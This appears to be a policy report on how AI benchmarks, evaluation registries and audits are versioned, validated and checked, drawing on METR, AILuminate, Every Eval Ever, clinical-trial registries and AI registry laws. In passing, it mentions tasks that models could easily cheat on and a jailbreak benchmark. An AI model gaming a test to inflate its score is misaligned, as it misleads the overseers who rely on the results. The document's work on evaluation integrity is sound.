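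### New versions and old scores

Replacing some of a test's items is less drastic than withdrawing the test, but it also affects earlier results. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. METR re-scored only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

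METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considers the improvement worth the change in what it measures. That seems right, but only because METR published both sets of estimates. A reader who saw only the new figures might have thought AI progress had suddenly sped up.

METR changed its tasks again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A time horizon measured on the new tasks therefore isn't directly comparable with METR's earlier estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

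The November update also includes open-ended tasks, which are closer to real research but can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America reported that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Scores on such tasks depend on who is judging, so a new version may need the same judges, or at least a set of old answers for new judges to practise on.

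Harder tasks are also expensive, because someone has to measure how long they take humans. In METR's January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

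MLCommons, an industry consortium, handles versions more like a software publisher. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chat systems respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. Version 1.0 began in English. MLCommons now also lists safety tests in French and Chinese, and a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a system's safeguards.

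AILuminate's grades are relative. A group of AI models counts the responses that break the guidelines, and MLCommons compares this number with the results of small open models that were among the best of their kind at the time. Suppose these reference models break the guidelines in 2 per cent of responses, and the next version of the test uses better ones that do so in 1 per cent. A system that stays at 2 per cent would first match the reference models and then break the guidelines twice as often as they do, without having changed. A grade therefore means little without its version number. Because anyone can keep a copy of an open model, the body can run the old reference models on every new version to see how much harder the test has become. METR could not do this with commercial models that were no longer available.

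AILuminate's working group includes experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, along with academics and civil society representatives, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Some of these companies make the kind of chat system the benchmark grades. They can contribute a lot to the list of hazards, but the hidden prompts are useful only if the companies' employees never see them. A standing body should publish who has access to the prompts and where they work.

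### Two ways to prove a method

Courts accepted some forensic methods for decades before anyone had properly tested them. NIST now examines such methods in *scientific foundation reviews*. A team collects the published studies and other data on a method, consults outside experts and assesses whether the evidence supports what practitioners claim. It publishes a draft for comment before the final report.

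NIST's 2023 review of bitemark analysis examined three assumptions behind the method: that each person's front teeth make a unique pattern, that skin records this pattern reliably, and that an examiner can read it well enough to rule a suspect in or out. NIST found that the data supported none of them. Lawyers can cite the report in court, although NIST can't ban the method.

Reviewers could assess the ministry's fraud test in the same way. They would check whether the old claims resemble new ones, whether the answer key is right, whether systems could have had access to the answers, and whether a better score leads to fewer honest claimants losing their benefits. They couldn't answer the last question from the benchmark alone, so they would have to follow real claims, including appeals, for months.

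Foundation reviews can take years, but the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. The body should therefore reserve full reviews for methods that many tests share, such as using one AI model to grade another. For a single test, it could have experts check 100 random items. If 16 per cent of the items are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, the sample will almost certainly contain more than five faulty ones. Random sampling also finds items that accept wrong answers, which an audit of failed items tends to miss.

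A laboratory can get bad results from a good method by applying it badly. In *proficiency testing*, a provider sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for these providers, requires them to be competent and impartial and to send every laboratory equivalent material. A common measure is z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the provider allows. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z of 3 or more in either direction is a failure.

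For AI, the provider could give ten evaluators the same frozen system and the same claims. Suppose the accepted result is that the system wrongly flags 6 per cent of honest claimants, and the provider allows a spread of 1 point. An evaluator that reports 9 per cent gets a z-score of 3 and fails. The provider would need a system that nobody can update during the exercise, which again favours open models. The provider could also plant faults, such as a file of answers in the test environment, to see which evaluators notice them.

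METR did something similar with its own staff when it changed the software that runs its tests. It ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new software, and in a paired comparison two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. Separate firms with their own prompts and settings would probably differ more. But agreement between evaluators doesn't validate the test, because they can all get the same score even if that score has nothing to do with fraud.

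### Secret questions or public ones

Keeping test items secret protects them from leaking into training data, while publishing them lets outsiders find mistakes. Benchmarks have settled this in different ways, as the cases that Truong and colleagues compare show:

| Test | Questions | Design and evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Secret while in use | Public, with validity studies |
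| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret, often even afterwards | Partly public |
| SEAL, from the company Scale AI | Secret | Mostly secret |
| HELM, from Stanford | Public | Public |
| Chatbot Arena | Supplied by users as they go | Partly public |

Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to keep their questions secret and make their design public, as the SAT does. They draw on economic models in which people find it harder to game an assessment when they don't know exactly how they will be scored. But they admit that the models' results depend on their assumptions, and that openness can be better if developers respond to a known test by actually improving their systems.

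Test questions are also harder to keep secret in AI evaluation than in an exam hall. Commercial models usually run on the developer's own servers, so an evaluator has to send the developer every question. The developer could log the questions and train on them later. A body that uses secret questions needs a contract that forbids this, or a copy of the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

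The best argument for openness is how much outsiders have found. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public. METR publishes data from its evaluations, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used the human completion times to test METR's conclusions. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

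The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were in individual items, so publishing only the benchmark's design would not have exposed them. Secret questions therefore also need some outside inspection. The body could let a few independent reviewers see the live items under a confidentiality agreement, and each year retire a quarter of the items and publish them with every system's answers. A test of 500 claims would then need 125 new ones a year. If the body chose the retired items at random, anyone could check the published answer keys and estimate how many of the remaining keys are wrong.

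## What AI registries record and who must file

A sound test is of little use to the labour ministry if its officials can't find the results. Public registries should help, but they record different things. An entry may describe an evaluation result, an AI system in use, a firm that audits AI, or a finished audit. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example of a repository for evaluation results. Governments run, plan or require the other kinds of registry.

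| An entry describes | Example | Who files | Is filing compulsory? | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation result | Every Eval Ever | Anyone, mostly from published results | No | A coalition of researchers |
| An AI system in use | EU database of high-risk AI | Developers, and public authorities that use the systems | Yes, from December 2027 | European Commission |
| An AI system in use | UK algorithmic transparency records | Government bodies | Yes, under government policy | UK government |
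| An auditor | California's AI Auditor Registry | Audit firms | Yes, from 2029, for audits tied to state law | Government Operations Agency |
| An audit | New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers, on their own websites | Yes, if the law covers their tool | Nobody |

### One evaluation result, field by field

Anyone can submit an entry to Every Eval Ever, and a maintainer accepts it after a program has checked the format. Each entry covers one run of one model. A real one, for a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, has these main fields:

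| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 0.2.2 | Yes |
| Identifier | Names of test and model, with a time stamp | Yes |
| Date of the record | 8 April 2026 | Yes |
| Type of source | A test run, as opposed to a figure copied from a document | Yes |
| Organisation | Arcadia Impact | Yes |
| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | Third-party | Yes |
| Testing software | Inspect AI, version 0.3.87 | Yes |
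| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, version of 19 February 2025 | Yes |
| Where the model ran | Anthropic's own service | No |
| Test | GAIA | Yes |
| Measure | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better | Yes |
| Score | 0.115 | Yes |

The score is exactly 3 divided by 26, so the evaluator probably used only 26 of GAIA's several hundred questions, which would give the score a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Readers have to work this out because the number of questions is an optional field, as are the date of the test, the model's settings and its answers to each question.

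Batzner and colleagues made as few fields compulsory as possible so that Every Eval Ever could include older results, which often lack details. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, but for 98 per cent of the results nobody had recorded which service ran the model. Such gaps can matter a lot. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a well-known exam-style benchmark with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. The repository keeps both results, and readers can see from the software field why they differ.

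About 71 per cent of the evaluation runs came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so most entries exist because somebody had already published a result. The repository cannot make developers file unpublished results.

The ministry should look first at the evaluator's relationship to the developer. "First-party" means the developer tested its own model, "third-party" means an outsider did, and "collaborative" means they tested it together. This matters because 98.2 per cent of the model and benchmark pairs examined in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) had results reported by only one party.

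However, the mark doesn't show who paid for the test or who made the benchmark. A reviewer in EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format, asked how to classify an evaluation when one company makes the model, makes the benchmark and runs the evaluation. OpenAI came close to this when it reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems it had selected. The reviewer suggested naming the evaluator, the benchmark's creator, the model's developer and the person who filed the entry. That would be better, since readers could then work out how they are related.

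### AI systems in use

Articles 49 and 71 of the EU's AI Act create a database of high-risk systems. The developer has to register such a system before putting it on the market. A public authority also has to register before using one, but a private company that only uses the system generally doesn't. If a labour ministry in the EU used AI to decide benefit claims, both the ministry and its supplier would have to register, because benefit decisions count as high-risk.

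The developer enters its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The developer also uploads its declaration that the system complies with the act, any certificate, and the instructions for use. The ministry would add its own contact details, a link to the developer's entry, a summary of its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, and a summary of its data protection assessment if the law requires one.

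None of these fields is for test results. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, so an official who read them could find a figure, but couldn't sort suppliers by it. Entries for police, migration and biometric systems go into a closed section that the public can't see.

A developer can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human. The developer must still register the system and give its reasons. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025, but the Council and the European Parliament kept it. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, so filing won't be compulsory until then.

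The United Kingdom already has a working register. Since February 2024, government policy, though not statute, has required departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. Each record covers who owns the tool, what it does, how staff use its output, what data it uses and what the risks are.

Coverage was poor at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, nearly a year after the policy began. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 had found that 37 per cent of 87 government bodies already used AI. Some tools are legitimately absent because they do purely internal work or because publication would be a security risk. But a benefit claimant who finds no record can't tell whether the department uses no such tool, has a good reason to leave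 one out, or hasn't filed.

### Auditors

California's registry will list people who audit AI systems. AB 1405, whose enacted text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open it by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This seems to include voluntary audits. That matters because no California law required an independent AI audit when the Senate Judiciary Committee examined an earlier draft in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

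Each auditor has to supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it carries out audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

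Auditors can black out trade secrets in the operating procedure. They have 90 days to report a change that makes their entry materially wrong. The agency publishes the entry with a registration number and a prominent statement that California does not endorse the auditor.

Auditors will pay an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 firms registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A small non-profit evaluator might not register. The agency can charge less, but the state would have to cover the rest.

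Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act doesn't require the agency to publish the reports, so a buyer might never learn of complaints against an auditor.

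The registry does not include the audits either. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and must keep a copy, with the supporting documents, for at least ten years. The labour ministry could look up the firm named on a test report, but could not see what that firm had found elsewhere.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill in 2025 and wanted voluntary assessments first. They argued that the state had no proper standards for AI auditors and no way to supervise them, so audits would vary in quality, "potentially breeding distrust in their results and in the technology" (quoted in Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, *AB 1405*, 2025).

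The bill had no outside sponsor. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which answered a similar objection from the Business Software Alliance in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The committee agreed that the field was young, but pointed out that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools, and that auditors could get certificates from professional bodies. TechEquity Action, a campaign group supporting the bill, argued that a young profession needs a framework to develop standards. It cited automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent that had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance, and said that audits might have caught the errors.

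The committee's answer is weak because the existence of many firms doesn't show that they are competent. The enacted text is somewhat stronger. It requires audit teams to have the necessary skills and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and it lets the agency adopt further professional standards. But the agency doesn't have to test anyone's competence before registering them, so the Chamber's objection will remain fair until the agency uses its powers. The objection is a better argument for an entrance test than for having no list, since without a list the ministry would know even less about the firms.

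### Audits that nobody can find

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires public audits but no central registry. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its own website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. It also compares these rates using "impact ratios". If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low one and keep using the tool.

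For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This evidence doesn't show that the 373 employers without an audit report, 95 per cent of the total, were ignoring the law.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means that its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decide. An employer with no audit on its website may use no tool, use one that a recruiter can easily overrule, have commissioned an audit and disliked the result, or be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true, a problem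 the researchers called "null compliance".

The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, which relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Job applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so few could have complained. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, but they too often lacked the information to confirm that the law applied.

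A better law would make every large employer file one of three statements: that it uses no such tool, that it uses one the law doesn't cover (with reasons), or that it uses one the law covers (with the audit attached). An empty entry would then mean that the employer hadn't filed. The EU's rule on systems that developers consider exempt was worth keeping because it works on the same principle.

### Registration before testing

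None of these registries would show the ministry a test that its supplier ran but did not disclose. Medicine has dealt with this problem through *preregistration*, which means filing a study's plan before the study begins. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. The entry states the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. For many trials, US law also requires results within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome.

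*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) shows how much can disappear without a registry. It compared 74 trials in the US drug regulator's files with what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded.

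Preregistration also makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes may explain part of this very large drop, such as better standard care, which is harder for a new treatment to improve on.

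Researchers still break the reporting rules. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law and found that only 41 per cent had reported on time and 1,523 had no results. But they could count the missing results and name who owed them, which nobody could do for New York's employers.

For AI, the gain would be similar. Suppose the developer's benefit-claims system gets 90 per cent of claims right on average, and the developer tests it on nine separate sets of 500 claims. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. The best of the nine scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so the developer can advertise 92 per cent without improving the system. If the developer had to register each test before running it, the ministry would see nine entries and could average the scores.

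Such an entry could be short. It would state the exact version of the system, the test, the number of claims, the main measure (say, the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged), how many runs the developer plans, and when the result is due. If that date passed without a result, the registry would mark the entry overdue. Every Eval Ever cannot record such plans, because each of its entries must contain a score. Reuel and colleagues likewise leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

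The clinical trial model of registration doesn't fully carry over to AI. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee. An AI test may take an afternoon on the company's own computers, so the developer could run it privately first and then register the plan only if it liked the score.

A standing body could prevent this for tests with secret questions by releasing the questions only after the developer had registered and scoring one attempt per registration. For public benchmarks, it would have to rely on signed statements and on auditors who inspect the developer's logs. Preregistration would therefore work best with hidden test sets like the one MLCommons keeps for AILuminate.

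Developers also run many tests while they build a model, and a registry of all of them would not be useful. The duty to file should cover only tests whose results a developer intends to use in public, such as in a sales offer or a safety claim. To protect plans for unreleased models, the registry could seal an entry until the day of release, or until a fixed date if the developer abandons the model.

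Medical journals could require preregistration because researchers wanted to publish in them, and large buyers of AI have similar leverage over suppliers. The labour ministry could, without a new law, state in its tender that it will disregard any score from a test the supplier had not registered in advance.

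## How registry entries are checked

If large buyers start to disregard unregistered tests, suppliers will file more entries, and some of these will be incomplete, careless or false. A registry's staff can check entries for gaps and contradictions fairly cheaply. Checking whether a score is true costs far more, because staff need the records behind it or have to run the test again.

### What reviewers do at ClinicalTrials.gov

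The US National Library of Medicine has run ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000. By July 2024 it covered more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. No AI registry has comparable experience of checking entries.

The first checks happen while the sponsor (usually the company or university responsible for the trial) fills in the form. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* describes drop-down menus, marks beside required fields and automatic warnings at four levels of severity. The sponsor must resolve every error before submitting the entry.

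A member of the library's staff then checks the entry against published criteria. The *ClinicalTrials.gov Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* cover a trial's plan in 13 modules, including its design, its outcome measures and who can take part. Reviewers look for apparent errors, deficiencies and inconsistencies, as the registry explained in *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019). They mark each problem as "major", which the sponsor must address, or "advisory", which it can ignore.

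In the registry's own example, a sponsor reports the "performance status" of 29 patients: 5 scored 0, 23 scored 1 and 1 scored 2. The counts correctly add up to 29, but readers can't tell whether a score of 2 is good or bad. The reviewer returns the entry, and the sponsor adds that the scale runs from 0 for fully active to 4 for completely disabled. An entry for the labour ministry's system would have the same fault if it gave an "error rate" of 6 per cent without explaining whether the system had flagged honest claimants or missed fraud.

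The sponsor has 25 days to correct its results after the registry notifies it of a problem. Heather Dobbins, the registry's lead results analyst, told a conference that some results go through several rounds of rejection, according to the trade publication In Vivo. The public used to be unable to see results until the sponsor had fixed every major problem. Since 2020 the library has posted results within 30 days, even if the review is unfinished, for trials that are covered by the reporting law and started on or after 18 January 2017. Entries posted before the review is finished carry a general notice and a short comment beside each major problem. The flagged versions stay in an archive after the sponsor corrects them.

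This is a good compromise for AI too, because under the old rule a sponsor could keep bad news hidden by correcting its entry slowly. But if a major model is released every two months, as in the earlier example, 30 days is half the time between releases, so an AI registry would need a shorter limit, perhaps a week.

Trial plans, unlike results, go online only after they pass review. The entry is then permanent, according to the *PRS User's Guide*, so a sponsor can't remove the entry for a trial that went badly.

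Reviewers do not check whether the submitted information is scientifically valid or relevant. Dobbins said they do not aim to check whether the data are of the highest possible quality. A sponsor that understated side effects consistently throughout its entry would probably pass review.

Some evidence suggests that posted trial results are accurate. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a comparison which found that posted results for trials of newly approved drugs largely agreed with reports by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. However, companies seeking drug approval know that the FDA will examine their data, while an AI developer that files a benchmark score usually faces no such inspection.

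### Missing information and unused fines

Entries can pass review and still lack important information. Only half of the completed trials examined in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a test of its statistical significance, for the first main outcome.

*The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* checked entries for early Covid-19 trials in several registries. In 43.9 per cent of entries, the treatment was inadequately described, mostly because the dose, frequency or duration was missing or unclear. Information on ethics review was missing from 40.2 per cent of all entries, but from 97.1 per cent of those on ClinicalTrials.gov. The high rate on ClinicalTrials.gov is probably due more to the design of its public record than to careless sponsors.

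The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the overdue trials that the reporting law very likely covers. DeVito and colleagues' 2020 study found none for 36 per cent of trials due to report. The lower figure may reflect a modest improvement, but the two analyses selected trials differently.

According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, the FDA can fine a sponsor $14,724 per day for each noncompliant study. That is more than $5 million a year for one trial. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, then a notice of noncompliance, and can impose a fine if the sponsor does not act within 30 days of the second notice.

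The FDA has sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 but only eight notices, and has imposed no fines, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more biotech companies received noncompliance letters in October.

The eight notices seem to have worked. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, called them highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists a response letter for six of them, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. But eight notices can't do much about thousands of missing results. On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a simpler measure, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

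Outsiders also help check registries. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists trials with overdue results and ranks sponsors, because the FDA does not track compliance publicly. A standing body for AI probably could not fine anyone, but it could easily publish such a list itself.

### Automatic checks on 102,000 AI results

Software can already do part of this work for AI evaluations. The main example is Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026. It takes results from Every Eval Ever, adds benchmark descriptions that an AI model has compiled from papers and websites, and checks for gaps and disagreements. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract and 101,955 in its main text).

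The software has to match names before it can compare anything, because the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It converts names to lower case, standardises the punctuation and separates versions from model families. For each name it then tries the following in order, and stops at the first match:

1. It looks for the exact name in a list of known aliases.
2. It compares simplified forms of the names.
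3. It removes a few known endings, such as those that mark compressed copies of a model.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and puts it forward for human review.

Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the software correctly matched 98.3 per cent of models, 86.7 per cent of measures and 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. If the software merges two benchmarks, it can report a disagreement that doesn't exist, and if it splits one benchmark into two, it can miss that two organisations tested the same thing. The researchers refined their matching rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new names may be lower.

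The software then computes four signals. In the table, a result group means all results for the same model, benchmark and measure.

| Signal | What the software checks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the entry give the basic settings for repeating the test? | 96.5% of result groups lack at least one |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark contain information? | The median benchmark is 10.7% complete |
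| Provenance | Who reported the result, and did anyone else? | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have one reporting party |
| Comparability | Do scores differ by more than 5% of the measure's range? | 51.9% of groups with several reporting organisations do |

The *reproducibility* check requires an entry to give the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Entries for tests of agents must also give details of the software, the plan and the limits on the agent. An entry is flagged if any of these is missing. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported on, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent. The signal is only a rough guide, because an entry can pass without giving the exact instructions to the model, and some commercial models don't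 let users set a temperature.

*Completeness* is the average score over the 28 fields, each scored 1 if it is full, 0 if it is empty and a fraction if only some of its parts are full. The median of 10.7 per cent equals 3 of the 28 fields. It is low mostly because Evaluation Cards has no description of most benchmarks, many of which may be well documented in their own papers. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the AI-compiled descriptions. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description were 93 per cent complete and the others 11 per cent.

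*Provenance* relies on what the entry states about the evaluator's relationship to the developer. When a result has only one source, that source is often a third party, as with GPT-5, where 186 of 213 results came from third parties. The 98.2 per cent figure therefore reflects how rarely anyone repeats a test, rather than developers reporting nearly everything themselves. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1 per cent, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 per cent.

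*Comparability* is the difference between the highest and lowest reported scores, divided by the range of the measure. Organisations reported scores from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. This gap of 14.2 points is far above the threshold of 5. Scores for Meta's Llama 3.2 on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro varied even more, from 20.9 to 61.8 per cent, but this may be a matching error, since Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes with very different abilities.

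The 51.9 per cent figure comes from only 181 groups, 94 of which exceeded the threshold. When the researchers counted all model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties, only 7.2 per cent showed such a gap. The fixed threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. If two organisations test the same system on separate sets of 100 questions, and the system is right 80 per cent of the time, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions each, a gap of 2 points would almost certainly be real, but the software wouldn't flag it.

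The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns that the cards do not certify or rank models, and that a blank means "not reported". Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when they could fill in all 28 fields for a worthless test.

### A checking procedure with seven steps

A standing body could combine automatic checks like these with human review. Suppose it receives 5,000 entries a year. The staff times below are rough assumptions.

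| Step | What it achieves | What it misses | Staff time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Finds blank fields and wrong formats | False information | Almost none |
| Plausibility | Finds impossible figures, contradictions and undefined terms | Errors that look reasonable | 20 minutes |
| Source document | Finds copying mistakes and wrong versions | Errors in the source itself | 2 hours |
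| Rerun of a sample | Finds undisclosed settings and invented scores | Faults in the test, such as a wrong answer key | 2 days, plus computing |
| Correction | Repairs honest mistakes | Changes that only hide a problem | 20 minutes to check the new version |
| Public flag | Warns readers while a problem remains | Readers who have already copied the score | A few minutes, or days if the filer objects |
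| Removal | Takes a false entry out of searches and comparisons | Copies on other websites | A day, including an appeal |

The first two steps should cover every entry. If staff also compare 500 entries with their source documents, rerun 60 tests and check corrections to a third of all entries, they need about 4,200 hours a year. That is the work of two or three people, not counting disputes or computing costs. Comparing all 5,000 entries with their sources would take 10,000 hours on its own.

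Plausibility checks often need only arithmetic. Reuel and colleagues, for example, checked their name matching on samples of 200 models, 200 measures and 200 benchmarks, but none of their three percentages gives a whole number out of 200 (98.3 per cent would be 196.6). The explanation is probably harmless, such as unclear cases that they left out, but a reviewer should ask for the actual counts.

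A rerun rarely gives exactly the same score, so the body should investigate only gaps too large to be due to chance, such as the 3.7 points in the earlier example of 500 claims. It should also rerun tests soon after filing, before the developer withdraws the model.

Corrections can also improve later entries. *Design, implementation and analysis of a quality assurance process for Informed Consents* describes a German medical registry that checked all 2,453 of its patients' consent forms. At first, only 53 per cent had no problems. Study staff received reports on the mistakes, and the number of faulty forms fell considerably in the year after April 2016. The registry had no comparison group, so the staff may have improved partly through practice, but such reports take little extra work once somebody has done the checking.

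When a registry removes an entry, it should keep the filer's name, the date and the reason. Otherwise a supplier could get rid of an embarrassing result by admitting to a serious error in its own entry.

### How many entries to check

If a share p of all entries is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 60 entries, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. A body that finds no errors in 60 entries can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. In general, when a sample of n entries contains no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. A limit of 1 per cent requires about 300 entries without an error, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000.

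A single error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that checkers notice every error. If they notice only four out of five, a sample of 60 in which they find none gives a limit of about 6 per cent. The body can measure how many errors its checkers miss by planting known errors in the entries it gives them.

The body must choose at random which entries to check, and filers must not know its choices in advance. Staff should also look at suspicious entries but must leave these out of the estimate.

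An overall error rate below 5 per cent may be acceptable for a list of chatbot scores, but in a registry of 5,000 entries it allows nearly 250 to be wrong. These could include every entry about systems that decide benefit claims. If there were 100 such entries, a random sample of 60 from the whole registry would contain about one of them on average, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it would contain none, so the body might not notice that all 100 were wrong.

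The body should therefore sample high-stakes entries separately and more heavily. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 of the 100 are wrong, it would have to check 45 and find no errors. Checking all 100 would take 200 hours, at two hours each. This would be worth the time, because one false entry in this group could lead a ministry to buy a system that wrongly stops thousands of payments.

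### Whether two checkers agree

The results of a sample depend on the people who check it. To see whether they apply the criteria in the same way, the body can give the same entries to two checkers who work separately. The share of entries on which they agree is misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

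Suppose two checkers each read 200 entries. Both reject the same 20 and approve the same 160, and each also rejects 10 that the other approves. They agree on 180 entries, or 90 per cent. Each rejects 15 per cent overall, so they would agree by chance on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

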